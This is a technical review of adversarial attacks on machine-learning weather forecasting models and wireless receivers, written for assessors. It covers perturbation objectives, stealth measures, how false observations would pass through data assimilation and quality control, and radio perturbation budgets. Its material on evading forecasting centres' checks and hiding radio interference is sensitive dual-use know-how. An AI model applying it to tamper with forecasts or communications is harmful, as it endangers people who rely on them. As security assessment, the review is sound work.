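An attacker may also be unable to produce some false forecasts. *Adversarial Attacks on Downstream Weather Forecasting Models* (2025) describes an attack on GraphCast combined with TempestExtremes, a program that picks out cyclone tracks from forecast maps. The attack first searches for a false forecast from which TempestExtremes would extract the desired track, then for an input change that would make GraphCast produce that forecast. In one set of tests, the desired tracks lay on average 440 km from the originals. The second search can fail because GraphCast makes all 38 steps of its forecast from two input states, and changing those two may not give enough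 control over the whole forecast. The input changes computed for Hurricane Irene (2011) altered the wind most, in concentrated areas, apparently because the search had to turn ordinary conditions into a hurricane.

### Limits on variables, region and smoothness

Arif and colleagues used a different kind of target for FourCastNet, a model that predicts 20 weather variables on a grid of 721 by 1,440 points. They tried to make its forecast for 24 hours ahead look like the weather 120 hours ahead. Their objective was to

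minimise ‖φ(Z₀ + δ) − t‖²,

where Z₀ is the starting state, φ is the 24-hour forecast, t is the target map and the expression as a whole is the sum of the squared differences between the two maps.

Arif and colleagues first set no cap on δ, and the altered forecast was closer to the target than to the true weather. This is weak evidence of a vulnerability, because without a cap an attacker could replace the starting state with the weather from four days later, and a sound model would then produce the target. They accept that a meteorologist could readily spot such an attack.

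Their main method, WAAPO, restricts what the attacker may change. In the tests it altered only the temperature at two metres, either everywhere or within a patch over South America that covers about 6% of the grid. The objective also includes two penalties, one for values outside a set range and one for roughness, measured by adding up the differences between neighbouring points. Neither penalty caps the size of the perturbation. The range limits are puzzling because each is described as the largest value of its field over five days, yet 19 of the 20 listed limits are below 0.00001.

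Perturbing temperature alone shifted the forecast about as much as in the test without limits. The regional version changed the forecast only over South America, but the temperatures there did not match the target. Arif and colleagues suggest that the model mixes information from neighbouring areas and so dilutes a local change. Without the roughness penalty, the perturbation was visible on the map as a block. The paper presents these results as maps from one starting state and reports no success rate.

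They do measure the perturbations' total size, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. They give it as a fraction of the total size of random noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 in all 20 variables. FourCastNet works with standardised variables, so 0.3 is three-tenths of a variable's usual spread. The ratios in the second column are theirs, and the other figures are calculated from those ratios and the number of values each version could change.

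| WAAPO version | Total size relative to the random noise | Share of input values changed | Typical change in each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature everywhere | 0.565 | 1 in 20 | 0.76 standard deviations |
| Temperature over South America | 0.105 | 1 in 346 | 0.59 standard deviations |

The global version puts its whole perturbation in one of 20 variables, so the typical change to that variable is 0.565 × 0.3 × √20 = 0.76 standard deviations, compared with 0.3 in each value for the random noise. Temperature at two metres in ERA5 has a standard deviation of about 21 °C across places and seasons, so the typical change would be roughly 16 °C for the global version and 12 °C for the regional one. If the published ratios follow the paper's formula, these perturbations are far too large to be imperceptible, even though their totals are smaller than that of the random noise.

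### Hiding the change in fine detail

Deng, Galib and colleagues (2025), in *FABLE*, define stealth more fully. An attack should produce the false forecast at the target without changing forecasts elsewhere (faithfulness). The altered input should stay near the original (closeness) and preserve the usual similarity between neighbouring places and between successive times (realism).

Their method separates coarse patterns from fine detail with Haar wavelets. For two neighbouring values a and b, the coarse part is (a + b)/√2 and the fine part is (a − b)/√2. Increasing the fine part raises a and lowers b by the same amount, so their average stays the same. FABLE makes this split along time, longitude and latitude, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 components. It then looks for new components C′ that

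minimise L(g(X′), Y′) + λ Σₖ ωₖ‖Cₖ − C′ₖ‖, subject to |X′ − X| ≤ ε for every input value.

The first term is the distance between the forecast g(X′) and the false target Y′. The second penalises changes to the components. Its weight ωₖ is 0.8 for a component that is fine in one direction, 0.5 for one that is fine in two and 0.2 for one that is fine in all three. FABLE does not change the component that is coarse in every direction. Most of the change therefore goes into fine detail, where it disturbs the large weather patterns least.

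Deng and colleagues measure closeness by the average size of the input changes. They measure realism with two statistics. Moran's I describes how closely values resemble those nearby, and temporal autocorrelation describes how closely they resemble earlier values at the same place. An attack scores well on realism if it barely changes either statistic.

The tests used two fairly small models. CLCRN forecasts temperature or rain at 1,320 points in North America, and an adapted FourCastNet forecasts temperature or sunlight at 2,048 points around the globe. This FourCastNet takes in 12 past maps of a single variable, so its results can't be compared directly with those for WAAPO. In the temperature tests, the target was a shift of 9 to 10 °C at one place, with smaller shifts around it. The table gives the results for FourCastNet's temperature forecasts, in standardised units and averaged over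 five runs, and lower numbers are better for the attacker.

| Method | Error at the target | Error elsewhere | Average input change | Change in Moran's I | Change in temporal autocorrelation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FABLE | 3.05 | 21.6 | 0.0087 | 0.0018 | 0.029 |
| ALA | 0.63 | 14.5 | 0.0207 | 0.0019 | 0.074 |
| TAAOWPF | 0.69 | 36.6 | 0.0210 | 0.0019 | 0.079 |
| STPGD | 6.09 | 52.4 | 0.0226 | 0.0023 | 0.060 |
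| One gradient step | 21.3 | 3,003 | 0.1000 | 0.0083 | 0.175 |
| Random noise | 37.6 | 6,237 | 0.1709 | 0.0435 | 0.225 |

ALA and TAAOWPF come from research on renewable-energy forecasts, and STPGD comes from research on traffic forecasts. ALA came much closer to the target than FABLE and changed the forecast less in other places. But FABLE was stealthier, with an average input change less than half the size of ALA's. Across all four datasets and five measures, FABLE came first in 11 of the 20 comparisons and ALA in five. The table has no row for an unaltered input, so it doesn't show how far each attack moved the forecast towards the target.

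CLCRN's rain forecasts were much harder to steer. FABLE left an error of 69.4 at the target, no better than random noise at 69.0, though it disturbed the rest of the forecast far less. The best attack left an error of 63.0. For GenCast, however, rain was the easiest of the three quantities to push to an extreme, so a test on one model and variable is a poor guide to another.

The setting of λ determines how much accuracy the attacker gives up for stealth. When Deng and colleagues raised it from zero to 0.0001 in attacks on CLCRN's temperature forecasts, the average input change fell by a factor of 50, from 0.0301 to 0.0006, while the error at the target rose only from 0.38 to 0.57. At a λ of 0.001, the error reached 2.05 and the attack lost most of its effect. For comparison, random noise left an error of 2.2 in the main test of the same model. Their main comparison used a λ of 0.000001,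 which made the attack far less stealthy than it could have been with little loss of accuracy. An assessor should try a range of settings before deciding that a method is easy to detect.

Testing at this scale is cheap. FABLE needed less than two minutes for 500 search steps on the adapted FourCastNet, using one graphics processor.

### Random noise and optimised changes compared

The FourCastNet results in the table above are the clearest evidence that optimised changes are more dangerous than random ones. The random noise was about eight times as large as ALA's changes and 20 times as large as FABLE's, yet its error at the target was still 60 times ALA's and 12 times FABLE's. The comparison favoured random noise, because Deng and colleagues generated several random candidates and kept the one whose forecast was closest to the target.

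Arif and colleagues make a similar comparison with the full FourCastNet. The model's developers had added random noise of 0.3 standard deviations to the starting state and found that the average of the resulting forecasts stayed close to the forecast from clean data. WAAPO's changes moved the forecast substantially with less energy, about a third of the noise's for the global version and about 1% for the regional version. This doesn't show that the model is insensitive to random noise, because averaging many forecasts cancels much of their individual error. A fairer test would compare single forecasts, with the random noise confined to the same variable and region as the attack.

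Imgrund and colleagues compared their attack on GenCast with other optimised attacks but not with random noise. They could easily add that control by shuffling each computed perturbation among the grid points and running the model again. Shuffling keeps the mean and standard deviation of every variable and removes only the alignment with the gradient. If the forecast then returned to normal, the effect would be due to the perturbation's direction, not its size.

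Testing a weather model with random noise can't replace searching for the worst-case input change. Weather centres already perturb their starting data to build ensembles, and a model can stay stable under perturbations like these even when a much smaller optimised change moves its forecast by several degrees.

### What each study counts as imperceptible

The three studies all describe their perturbations as hard to notice, but they measure this differently.

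| Study | Firm limits on the perturbation | What it should resemble | Size of the temperature changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imgrund and colleagues | Zero mean, and a standard deviation tied to 0.25% of the background error | Ordinary forecast error | 0.0025 or 0.07 °C, for a background error of 1 °C |
| Arif and colleagues | Chosen variable and region | A smooth map within a set range | Typically 12 to 16 °C, by the calculation above |
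| Deng and colleagues | No value may move by more than 2.5 standard deviations | The original's patterns in space and time | On average about 0.2 °C |

The last entry is for FourCastNet, where an average change of 0.0087 standard deviations is 0.18 °C. The study's formal cap was 2.5 standard deviations, which allowed a single temperature to change by 53 °C. The perturbations stayed small only because larger ones were unnecessary, so a defender who quoted the cap as the perturbation budget would greatly overstate what the attack used.

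Only Imgrund and colleagues tied the limit on changes to the normal error of the data, so their limit is the most useful for judging whether a weather centre would notice. But they did not require the changes to form a natural-looking pattern, and they acknowledge that a check for physical inconsistencies might reveal them. Deng and colleagues measured patterns, but only within a single variable. WAAPO changed the temperature and left the related wind and pressure fields as they were. Arif and colleagues count this as a success, but a check that compares those fields could find the mismatch.

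A stricter test would combine these limits by capping each variable relative to its background error, preserving the patterns in space and time, and keeping temperature, wind and pressure consistent with one another. Each added limit leaves the attacker fewer possible changes, so the false extremes would probably need a larger budget than the 0.08% or less that was enough for GenCast, though none of the three studies measured how much larger.

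## Checking whether the attack would work in an operational forecasting centre

The tests on weather models changed the gridded starting data directly. Someone who controls a satellite or a few weather stations can change only observations, which the forecasting centre combines with its other information about the atmosphere to produce the starting data. Whether the attack would work in practice depends on how much of a false reading reaches the starting data and what pattern it forms there.

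### How observations become an analysis

Data assimilation runs in a cycle, typically every six hours. The centre first runs its physics-based model forward from the previous analysis to get a short-range forecast of current conditions, which meteorologists call the background. It then calculates what each instrument would have read if the background were correct. For a thermometer, this means interpolating between grid points. For a satellite, the software calculates how much radiation that atmosphere would send up to the sensor.

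The departure is the difference between the actual reading and the calculated one. After screening and correcting the readings, the centre searches for the atmospheric state that best fits both the background and the observations. This state, called the analysis, is the starting point for the next cycle's background. In a common method called 4D-Var, the search runs the forecast model many times to match readings taken at different moments. *HealDA* (Gupta, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026) gives a breakdown of ECMWF's operations in which assimilation accounts for roughly 40% of the computing.

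For a single temperature, the best fit is the x that minimises

(x − b)²/σ_b² + (y − x)²/σ_o²,

where b is the background, y is the reading, and σ_b and σ_o are the standard deviations of their errors. The solution is

x = b + K(y − b), with K = σ_b²/(σ_b² + σ_o²).

Suppose the background is 10 °C with a standard error of 1 °C, and a thermometer with a standard error of 2 °C reads 12 °C. K is 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2, so the analysis is 10.4 °C. If somebody adds 0.5 °C to the reading, the analysis rises by only a fifth of that, to 10.5 °C.

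More observations dilute a false reading further. With n equally good, independent readings of the same temperature, falsifying one of them shifts the analysis by 1/(n + 4) of the falsification. The table shows how large the falsification would have to be to shift the analysis by 0.0025 °C or 0.07 °C, the two possible sizes of the GenCast perturbation.

| Readings of the same temperature | Share of one false reading that survives | Falsification needed for 0.0025 °C | Falsification needed for 0.07 °C |
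|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0.013 °C | 0.35 °C |
| 10 | 7.1% | 0.035 °C | 0.98 °C |
| 100 | 0.96% | 0.26 °C | 7.3 °C |

All but the last of these falsifications are smaller than the thermometer's own error, so it matters which size is right. Ueyama, Kawamoto and Kera (2026) reran the GenCast attack in *Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions*, a study of how to reduce rainfall. They set its limit at 0.07 in normalised units, which they say follows the original implementation. This supports the larger figure if the unit is the background error, and means the perturbations were even larger if the unit is each variable's usual spread.

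A real analysis contains millions of values, so x, b and y become long lists and K becomes a matrix with one column per observation. Each column is the pattern of changes that one reading makes to the analysis, usually a smooth bump that also adjusts related variables such as wind and pressure. Someone who controls one satellite can only combine that satellite's patterns, whereas the GenCast search could change every grid value separately. This limit may rule out the most harmful perturbations, but the remaining ones would keep wind and pressure closer to their natural balance, so a check for physical inconsistencies would be less likely to find them. Imgrund and his co-authors did not run their perturbations through an assimilation system, so their results don't show how much of the effect would survive.

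The closest evidence comes from *Domain-Adaptive Data Assimilation for Global AI Weather Forecasting* (Seo, Brenowitz and colleagues, 2026), although the study did not test attacks. It gave a learned assimilation method artificial temperature readings at scattered points over the Tibetan Plateau, shifted by between −5 and +5 °C. The analysis moved in the same direction as the readings and roughly in proportion, even at points in the region that had no reading. Outside the region, the typical change stayed below about 0.08 °C. The effect faded over ten days of forecasts, but the warm and cold versions remained different. False readings can therefore pass through assimilation and alter a learned model's forecast. However, these shifts were large and uniform, and the method finds its analysis by backpropagating through the forecast model, so an operational centre's system could respond differently.

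### Quality control

Imgrund and colleagues describe operational quality control as hand-written rules that mainly check whether a reading is close to the best available estimate and agrees with other readings nearby in space and time.

The first check measures how far a reading departs from the short-range forecast. In the one-variable example, the departures of unfalsified readings have a standard deviation of √(1² + 2²) = 2.2 °C. If the centre rejects any reading whose departure is more than four times that, or 8.9 °C, a falsification of 0.5 °C would almost never cause a rejection. The 5 °C jump at Charles de Gaulle airport would usually pass too, and the 7.3 °C falsification in the table would push only about a quarter of readings over the limit. Actual limits vary, but a centre can't make them very tight, because a reading that disagrees with the forecast may be the first sign of a storm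 the forecast missed.

Comparing observations with their neighbours could have caught the Paris jump, which no other station in the area recorded. This check is less useful against a satellite's operator, who could shift adjacent readings together so that they still agreed. The shifted readings would differ slightly from those of other satellites, but by less than the noise in the other satellites' readings.

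Centres also correct bias by averaging each instrument's departures over time and subtracting any lasting offset. If a satellite channel reads 0.5 °C too warm for weeks, this correction removes most of the error, whether it comes from ageing or sabotage. A computed perturbation would largely go uncorrected, because it changes with the weather and can average out to nearly zero. False data could also shift the background itself, and the correction would then adjust accurate instruments to match it. Leaving some trusted measurements uncorrected reduces this risk.

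Imgrund and colleagues argue that rules designed for natural errors cannot catch subtle, worst-case ones. This is plausible for perturbations as small as theirs, but they did not test the claim against a centre's actual checks. Gupta and colleagues point out that centres tune the error estimates, bias corrections and quality-control rules by hand when they add or update a sensor, so an assessor needs to ask about the checks on each important instrument.

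### Would the attacker have the model's parameters?

Many leading models are public, but Imgrund and colleagues accept that keeping a model secret would seriously hinder their attack. An attacker without the parameters would normally have to try many inputs. A model that makes one forecast every 12 hours allows two trials a day, so even 1,000 trials, which the researchers consider very few for this kind of attack, would take 500 days. The attacker could instead train an imitation of the model on its published forecasts, but this would also be slow without control over the inputs.

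Even with the model's parameters, the attacker would have to compute the perturbation before the analysis existed. Imgrund and colleagues suggest predicting the two input states from the two before them. The error in that prediction would be at least roughly as large as the background error, which is between 14 and 400 times the size of the perturbation, depending on how one reads their perturbation budget. The perturbation might still work, since similar weather can produce similar gradients. But their published procedure computes it from the true states, so the reported results do not show how well it would work if computed from an inaccurate prediction.

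### Could the attacker keep the change going?

Imgrund and colleagues accept that the attacker would have to alter each new forecast until people had acted on it. They add that repeating the attack might help the attacker, because each background forecast carries forward the influence of earlier observations. The attacker could then make smaller changes over a longer period.

The one-variable example shows when this would work. Suppose the attacker adds the same amount, d, to one reading in every cycle, and the forecast carries the resulting error forward unchanged. With n readings, the error in the analysis settles at d/n. With only one reading, the error starts at 20% of d and reaches 83% after eight cycles, or two days. With 100 readings, it starts at 0.96% of d and never exceeds 1%.

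Continuing to falsify data helps an attacker mainly where few independent instruments report. Bias correction also removes falsifications that stay constant. To avoid this, the attacker would have to recompute the falsification as the weather changed and get it past the checks every time.

### Would other instruments outweigh one satellite?

Imgrund and colleagues meant their perturbation limit to allow for this. But the limit assumes an average share of 1% per satellite, and they did not measure any satellite's effect on an analysis.

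The assumption overstates the attacker's power in some respects. A polar-orbiting satellite covers only about half of the Earth in a six-hour cycle, while the experiment changed the whole grid. Many weather satellites measure radiation, which depends more directly on temperature and humidity than on wind, so an attacker who altered their data could change the wind values only indirectly, through assimilation.

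It may be too strict in other respects. A satellite that supplied ten of the 100 readings in the table would need to shift each one by 0.73 °C, not 7.3 °C, to move the analysis by 0.07 °C. The satellite would have more influence where few other instruments were available. A centre could measure this influence by rerunning a past assimilation offline with small changes to one satellite's readings and recording how the analysis changes.

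### Would a second model give the right forecast?

Running an ensemble does not by itself protect a forecast from false readings. ECMWF starts its physics-based ensemble from several parallel assimilations, which represent uncertainty in the starting state. But if all of them use the same false readings, the whole ensemble can shift.

A separate model is more useful, provided the perturbation does not mislead both models. Ueyama and colleagues tested this on 219 extreme rainfall events from 2022. They computed changes to temperature and wind that reduced the rain GenCast forecast for 12 hours later, then applied the same changes to GraphCast's input. They compared the GenCast attack with their own method, which steers GenCast's denoising to keep the altered state closer to realistic weather.

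| Method | Rain removed in GenCast | Rain removed in GraphCast | Success in GenCast | Success in GraphCast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack from Imgrund and colleagues | 95% | 48% | 100% | 81% |
| Guided denoising, strongest setting | 85% | 56% | 100% | 89% |

Success here means the share of grid points with extreme rain that fell below the threshold after the attack. The attack had half as much effect on rainfall in the second model but still pushed most of these points below the threshold. Privately fine-tuning a public model may therefore offer little protection. GenCast and GraphCast have the same developer and both learned from ERA5, so perturbations may transfer less well between models that have less in common.

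Imgrund and colleagues also doubt that checking against a physics-based forecast would reliably reveal an attack. If forecasters consulted it only when the learned model predicted extreme weather, they would miss an attack that hid a storm. If the two forecasts disagreed, they would not know which was wrong. These arguments count against occasional checks, but are weaker when a centre compares the two forecasts every time.

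### Physics-based models and singular vectors

Physics-based models are also highly sensitive to some small changes in their input, and meteorologists have searched for those changes for more than 30 years. Random noise works poorly for building an ensemble because much of it decays, so forecasters look for patterns that grow.

Over a short period, a small error δ turns into roughly Aδ, where the matrix A describes how the model responds around that day's weather. The error grows by the factor

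‖Aδ‖/‖δ‖,

where the bars mean total size. The leading singular vector is the pattern δ that makes this factor largest. ECMWF's ensemble used singular vectors when it went into operation in late 1992, according to *The ECMWF Ensemble Prediction System* (2018).

A model with two variables shows how such growth can occur in an apparently stable system. In each step, x becomes 0.9x + 4y and y becomes 0.8y. An error of 1 in x shrinks to 0.9. An error of 1 in y becomes 4 in x and 0.8 in y, with a total size of √(4² + 0.8²) = 4.1. A combination of errors in both variables can grow by a factor of up to 4.2. Every error eventually dies away if the model keeps running, but a forecaster who needed the answer after one step would already have been misled.

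Finding a singular vector is similar to finding an adversarial perturbation under an energy cap. The singular vector changes the forecast as much as possible in any direction, while an attacker wants a particular change, such as less rain over one city. For small changes, the leading growth factor is therefore an upper limit on how much the attacker's perturbation can grow, as long as both calculations measure size in the same way. Critics of singular vectors have objected that the results depend strongly on how size is measured.

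The same search works on learned models. Winkler and Denhard (2025) applied it to the 24-hour version of Huawei's Pangu-Weather in *Arnoldi Singular Vector perturbations for machine learning weather prediction*. Their method adds a small perturbation, runs an ordinary forecast, subtracts the unperturbed forecast and uses the difference to choose the next perturbation. After several rounds, it combines the results into the patterns that grow most. Pangu-Weather damps random noise, but these patterns grew from the start of the forecast.

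The method needs no gradient, so a centre could apply it to both its physics-based model and its learned model. Comparing their largest growth factors would directly test whether the learned model is more vulnerable.

### How small errors grow

Very small errors grow differently in learned models than in physics-based ones. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, found that the smallest errors grew by orders of magnitude within a day or two in physics-based models. In typical learned models, errors of every size grew at the same exponential rate, so the models were still sensitive to their starting data but lacked the true butterfly effect.

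They argue that the cause is training data that leaves out small, fast processes. They tested this with versions of Pangu-Weather that use different time steps. In the one-hour version, tiny errors grew much faster, more like those in a physics-based model. But its forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days, compared with 9.3 for the 24-hour version.

*Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) examined the spread within 50-member ensembles from four newer models, including GenCast and AIFS. Differences between members grew realistically at scales of 4,000 km or more. At about 400 km, three of the models began with roughly as much spread as ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, which left little room for growth. The fourth, a hybrid called NeuralGCM, began with less than a tenth as much and did not catch up. The comparison covers a single starting date.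 It is also only indirect evidence about attacks, because the learned models' spread came from their internal random numbers and not from altered inputs.

The missing butterfly effect might help an attacker. In a physics-based model, small errors in the attacker's estimate of the starting state would grow quickly and could swamp the planned change. Errors grow more slowly in a learned model, which could make its response easier to predict. This is an inference from the growth rates, and neither group tested it.

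The GenCast attack also seems to exploit more than ordinary atmospheric instability. Forecast errors roughly double each day, according to Gupta and colleagues, so an error of 0.07 °C would typically grow to about 0.3 °C in two days. The attack raised the forecast temperature at its targets by an average of 24.6 °C. The difference is very large, even though the comparison is rough because the doubling rate describes average errors and the attack concentrated its effect on one place.

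Ueyama and colleagues found other signs of unrealistic behaviour. The attack made its largest changes high in the atmosphere, although the extreme rain forms mainly in the lower and middle layers. In some cases, rain almost vanished from the target area without increasing nearby, whereas their guided method moved some of it to neighbouring areas. The attack also disturbed the pattern of extreme rain elsewhere in the world. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match with the original forecast, the attack scored between 0.47 and 0.58, and the guided method scored at least 0.96.

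Learned and physics-based models are therefore both sensitive to carefully chosen changes, but the learned ones probably have additional weaknesses. Running the altered GenCast inputs through a physics-based model would be a better test. Ueyama and colleagues did not do this, and they warn that it would be difficult because physics-based models need balanced starting data. A perturbation without that balance may quickly decay.

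### Models that forecast directly from observations

Newer systems replace some or all of conventional data assimilation with a neural network. HealDA turns 24 hours of observations, around 10 million numbers, into an analysis in less than a second on one graphics processor. Forecasts that start from this analysis lose less than a day of accuracy compared with those that start from ERA5. FuXi Weather also uses a learned assimilation step but keeps a short-range forecast as an input, which its developers found crucial where observations were sparse. GraphDOP skips the gridded analysis and learns to predict future observations. Beucler and colleagues point out that these systems still depend partly on physics-based models, since even the observational products they use contain physical modelling.

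Removing the conventional step could make an attack easier. In the one-variable example, K lies between 0 and 1, so the analysis can never move further than the false reading, but a neural network has no such guaranteed limit. HealDA also takes no short-range forecast as input, so a centre that relied on it would have to produce one separately to keep the first quality-control check.

Imgrund and colleagues warn that an attacker could compute gradients for individual observations in such a system, without working out how assimilation would change them. The same gradients would allow a much more realistic safety test. An assessor could search for an attack that alters only one satellite's readings, set the perturbation budget relative to that instrument's noise, and measure the effect on the final forecast. Neither Imgrund and colleagues nor Gupta and colleagues report such a test.

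## Testing radio systems that use machine learning

A radio attacker has to transmit the perturbation, which changes on the way and mixes with the receiver's noise, whereas someone with write access to weather data can put a chosen number directly into a file. A radio test that feeds the perturbation directly into the model omits the effects of transmission and noise, much as the GenCast experiment omitted data assimilation.

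### The received signal

A receiver converts the incoming wave into a series of samples. Each sample is a complex number that records the wave's strength and its phase, which is how far the wave has got through its cycle. Sample number j is

r(j) = h(j)·x(j) + g(j)·δ(j − τ) + n(j),

where x is the transmitted signal, δ is the perturbation and n is the receiver's noise. The factor h describes the path from the transmitter and g the path from the attacker. Each scales the strength of the wave and rotates its phase. The delay τ is the number of samples by which the perturbation arrives late. Kim, Sagduyu and colleagues (2020), in *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Modulation Classifier over Wireless Channels*, used this equation without the delay.

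As in the weather tests, the search looks for the δ that causes the most errors within a budget, usually a cap on total energy. The perturbation-to-noise ratio (PNR) gives the strength of what arrives:

PNR = 10 log₁₀(received perturbation power ÷ noise power).

At a PNR of −10 decibels, the perturbation has a tenth of the noise's power, so it raises the total power by 10 log₁₀ 1.1, or 0.41 decibels. Thermal noise would rise by the same amount if the circuit warmed from 17 °C to 46 °C. If a signal ten times as strong as the noise is also present, the perturbation raises the total from 11 to 11.1 times the noise power, or by 0.04 decibels. Whether a monitor could detect such a rise depends on how long it averages and how steady the noise is.

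Studies of learned transmitter-receiver pairs often limit the perturbation relative to the wanted signal rather than the noise. Adding the signal-to-noise ratio in decibels to the perturbation-to-signal ratio gives the perturbation-to-noise ratio. If the signal is 10 decibels above the noise, a perturbation 20 decibels below the signal is 10 decibels below the noise. This limit lets the perturbation grow relative to the noise as reception improves, so on a good link a perturbation much weaker than the signal can still be well above the noise.

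An assessor should also check whether a published limit applies to transmitted or received power. Kim and his co-authors limit the power the attacker transmits. If their path-loss figure is read in the usual way, distance alone reduces that power by 27 decibels by the time it reaches the receiver in their simulated city.

### A worked example with two messages

Suppose a receiver uses a block of seven complex samples, or 14 real numbers, to decide which of two messages was sent. The noise in each number has a standard deviation of 1, and the clean signal lies 3 standard deviations from the boundary between the two messages.

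At a perturbation-to-noise ratio (PNR) of −10 decibels, the perturbation's total energy is 14 × 0.1 = 1.4 times the noise variance. If all of it goes in one direction, it can push the signal √1.4 = 1.18 standard deviations of the noise towards the boundary. Random jamming of equal power spreads over all 14 directions and raises the noise's standard deviation only from 1 to √1.1 = 1.05.

| Interference | Blocks decoded wrongly |
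|---|---|
| None | 0.13% |
| Random jamming | 0.21% |
| Perturbation aimed at the boundary | 3.5% |
| One fixed perturbation for both messages | 1.7% |
| Perturbation that arrives with a random phase | 0.85% |

An attacker who doesn't know which message is coming has to use one perturbation for both possible messages. It pushes one message towards the decision boundary and the other away from it, which halves the average damage. If the attacker doesn't know the phase, the perturbation will sometimes push the signal the wrong way and help the receiver.

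A jammer would need about 17 times the power of the aimed perturbation to cause errors in 3.5% of blocks, and would raise the noise level by 4.4 decibels instead of 0.41. In the earlier open-space example, a transmitter one kilometre away needed 9 milliwatts to match the receiver's noise. By that calculation, the perturbation would take 0.9 milliwatts and the jamming about 16. Both are far below the 200 milliwatts of a mobile phone, so the difference matters little, and the perturbation's only real advantage is that it is harder to notice.

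This example involves no neural network. A conventional receiver would lose just as many blocks, because the harm comes from aiming the interference at a decision boundary, and every digital receiver has decision boundaries. If testers attack a learned receiver and compare the damage only with that from random jamming, they can't determine how much of it is due to machine learning. They also need to attack a conventional receiver as a control.

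### What a wrong output does to the service

| Function | What the model produces | Effect of a wrong output |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying the signal type | A label for the modulation | The receiver decodes by the wrong rules, or a monitor misidentifies a transmission |
| Estimating the channel | The change in strength and phase along the path | The receiver corrects the signal wrongly and blocks fail |
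| Reporting channel state | A compressed report from phone to base station | The base station shapes its transmission for the wrong conditions |
| Choosing a beam | A direction | The signal weakens or drops out |
| Allocating power | Each user's share | Some connections slow down and others suffer interference |
| Learned transmitter-receiver pair | The received message | The wrong message comes out |

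Modulation is the way a transmitter turns bits into changes in a signal's strength and phase. Researchers have studied attacks on modulation classifiers heavily, but the results matter little for ordinary phone calls, because the base station signals to the phone which modulation it is using. Spectrum monitors depend more on such classifiers, and so might a system that authenticates users with signal sensors in several places, an example from *Channel-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Wireless Signal Classifiers* (Kim, Sagduyu and colleagues, 2020). The paper also lists published attacks on power allocation, beam selection and channel-state reports.

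A channel estimator affects a connection more directly. The receiver divides each sample by its estimate of h to undo the effect of the path. QPSK, a common modulation, sends two bits at a time by choosing among four phases 90° apart. If the estimate's phase is off by a little more than 45°, the receiver mistakes every symbol for a neighbouring one, even without noise.

Mobile networks attach a checksum to each block and resend the blocks that fail the check. They also adjust the modulation to the conditions, typically so that about one first transmission in ten fails, and send fewer bits per symbol when failures increase. A successful attack on the estimator would therefore mostly slow the connection, though a service that can't wait for blocks to be resent, such as remote control of machinery, could fail.

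Errors in a beam or a channel-state report also reduce speed. A base station with 64 antennas can strengthen a signal by up to 18 decibels by aiming it. If a wrong choice loses all of that gain, a link with a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 decibels falls to 2 decibels, and its theoretical maximum rate drops to about a fifth, from 6.7 to 1.4 bits per second for each hertz of bandwidth. A false channel-state report can also cause interference for other phones, because a base station that serves several at once uses the reports to keep their signals apart. For power allocation, a simple rule can confirm that the shares don't exceed the total available, but not that they suit the users.

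A checksum can't detect errors in DeepJSCC's output, because DeepJSCC reconstructs an approximate picture and has no exact bits to verify. Liu and colleagues describe goal-oriented systems that go further and transmit only what a receiving AI system needs for its task. A perturbation could then change the result of the task while the link appeared to work normally. If these systems ever carry essential data, such an error would be more serious than a change in the speed of a phone connection.

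### The simulations of 2020

Kim's group used simulations and did not transmit anything, although the title of their first paper includes "over-the-air". Their neural network identified which of 11 modulation types a signal used, based on 128 complex samples. The data set held 220,000 signals, half for training and half for testing, and the main tests used a signal-to-noise ratio of 10 decibels.

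Earlier studies added the perturbation directly to the receiver's input, which amounts to setting g to 1. When Kim and colleagues sent such perturbations through a simulated fading path, the classifier's accuracy at low PNR stayed close to its accuracy without an attack. The path had changed the strength and phase of each sample, so the perturbation no longer pointed in the harmful direction. Perturbations that took the path into account reduced accuracy significantly at the same PNR. The most effective version aimed for any wrong label, which allowed more possible directions than aiming for one of the ten wrong labels.

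These were white-box attacks, in which the attacker knew the classifier's parameters, the incoming signal and the path. The group then tested attackers who knew less, and found that knowing the path helped more than knowing the signal. A fixed perturbation computed from 40 recorded signals, with exact knowledge of the path, did better than one computed for the actual signal with only statistical knowledge of the path.

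Black-box attacks were weaker. In the journal version, Kim and colleagues computed a perturbation on a substitute network with the same design but different training data, and it performed about as well as the attack with statistical knowledge of the path. When the substitute had one extra layer, the attack did only about as well at high PNR as the one that ignored the path.

The journal version also tested two receivers at once. A perturbation computed for one receiver had no effect on the other because their paths differed, but one computed for both paths fooled both classifiers, as long as the attacker knew both paths.

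Kim, Sagduyu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks with Multiple Antennas Against Deep Learning-Based Modulation Classifiers*, found that several separate attackers with one antenna each did no better than a single attacker with the same total power. One attacker with several antennas did much better by sending each sample from the antenna with the strongest path to the receiver. An assessor should consider the attacker's equipment as well as its power.

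### Learned transmitter-receiver pairs

In an autoencoder radio, one neural network turns each message into a short block of samples and another turns the received block back into a message. Developers train the two together so that the signals stay distinguishable after noise and fading. The usual measure of failure is the block error rate, the share of messages that the second network decodes incorrectly.

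Ho, Lang and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary-based Transfer Learning for Physical Attack on End-to-End Autoencoder Communications*, simulated three small systems that send 3 bits in 5 samples, 4 bits in 7, or 6 bits in 11. The attack uses one fixed perturbation for every message, so the attacker needn't know what the transmitter is about to send. The search maximises

the probability that ŝ ≠ s, subject to ‖δ‖² ≤ P_max,

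where s is the message sent, ŝ is the message decoded, and the probability covers all messages and the random noise. The researchers used a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of candidate perturbations, combines and mutates the best, and needs no gradient. At the highest power tested, it caused roughly two to six times as many errors as two existing gradient-based attacks. A supplier that tested its receiver only with those faster methods would have understated the error rate.

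The search can also overstate how much harm a perturbation does. In one test, the genetic algorithm scored each candidate on a single noise draw per message, and the winner appeared to spoil 68% of blocks. On fresh noise it spoiled only 24%, so its score was partly luck. Scoring on ten draws per message narrowed the gap to 39% against 25%, but the search took six times as long and the final perturbation was not measurably more harmful. Searching with a single draw is good enough, provided that the tester measures the result again on fresh noise. Ho and colleagues used 16,000 fresh received blocks for each measurement.

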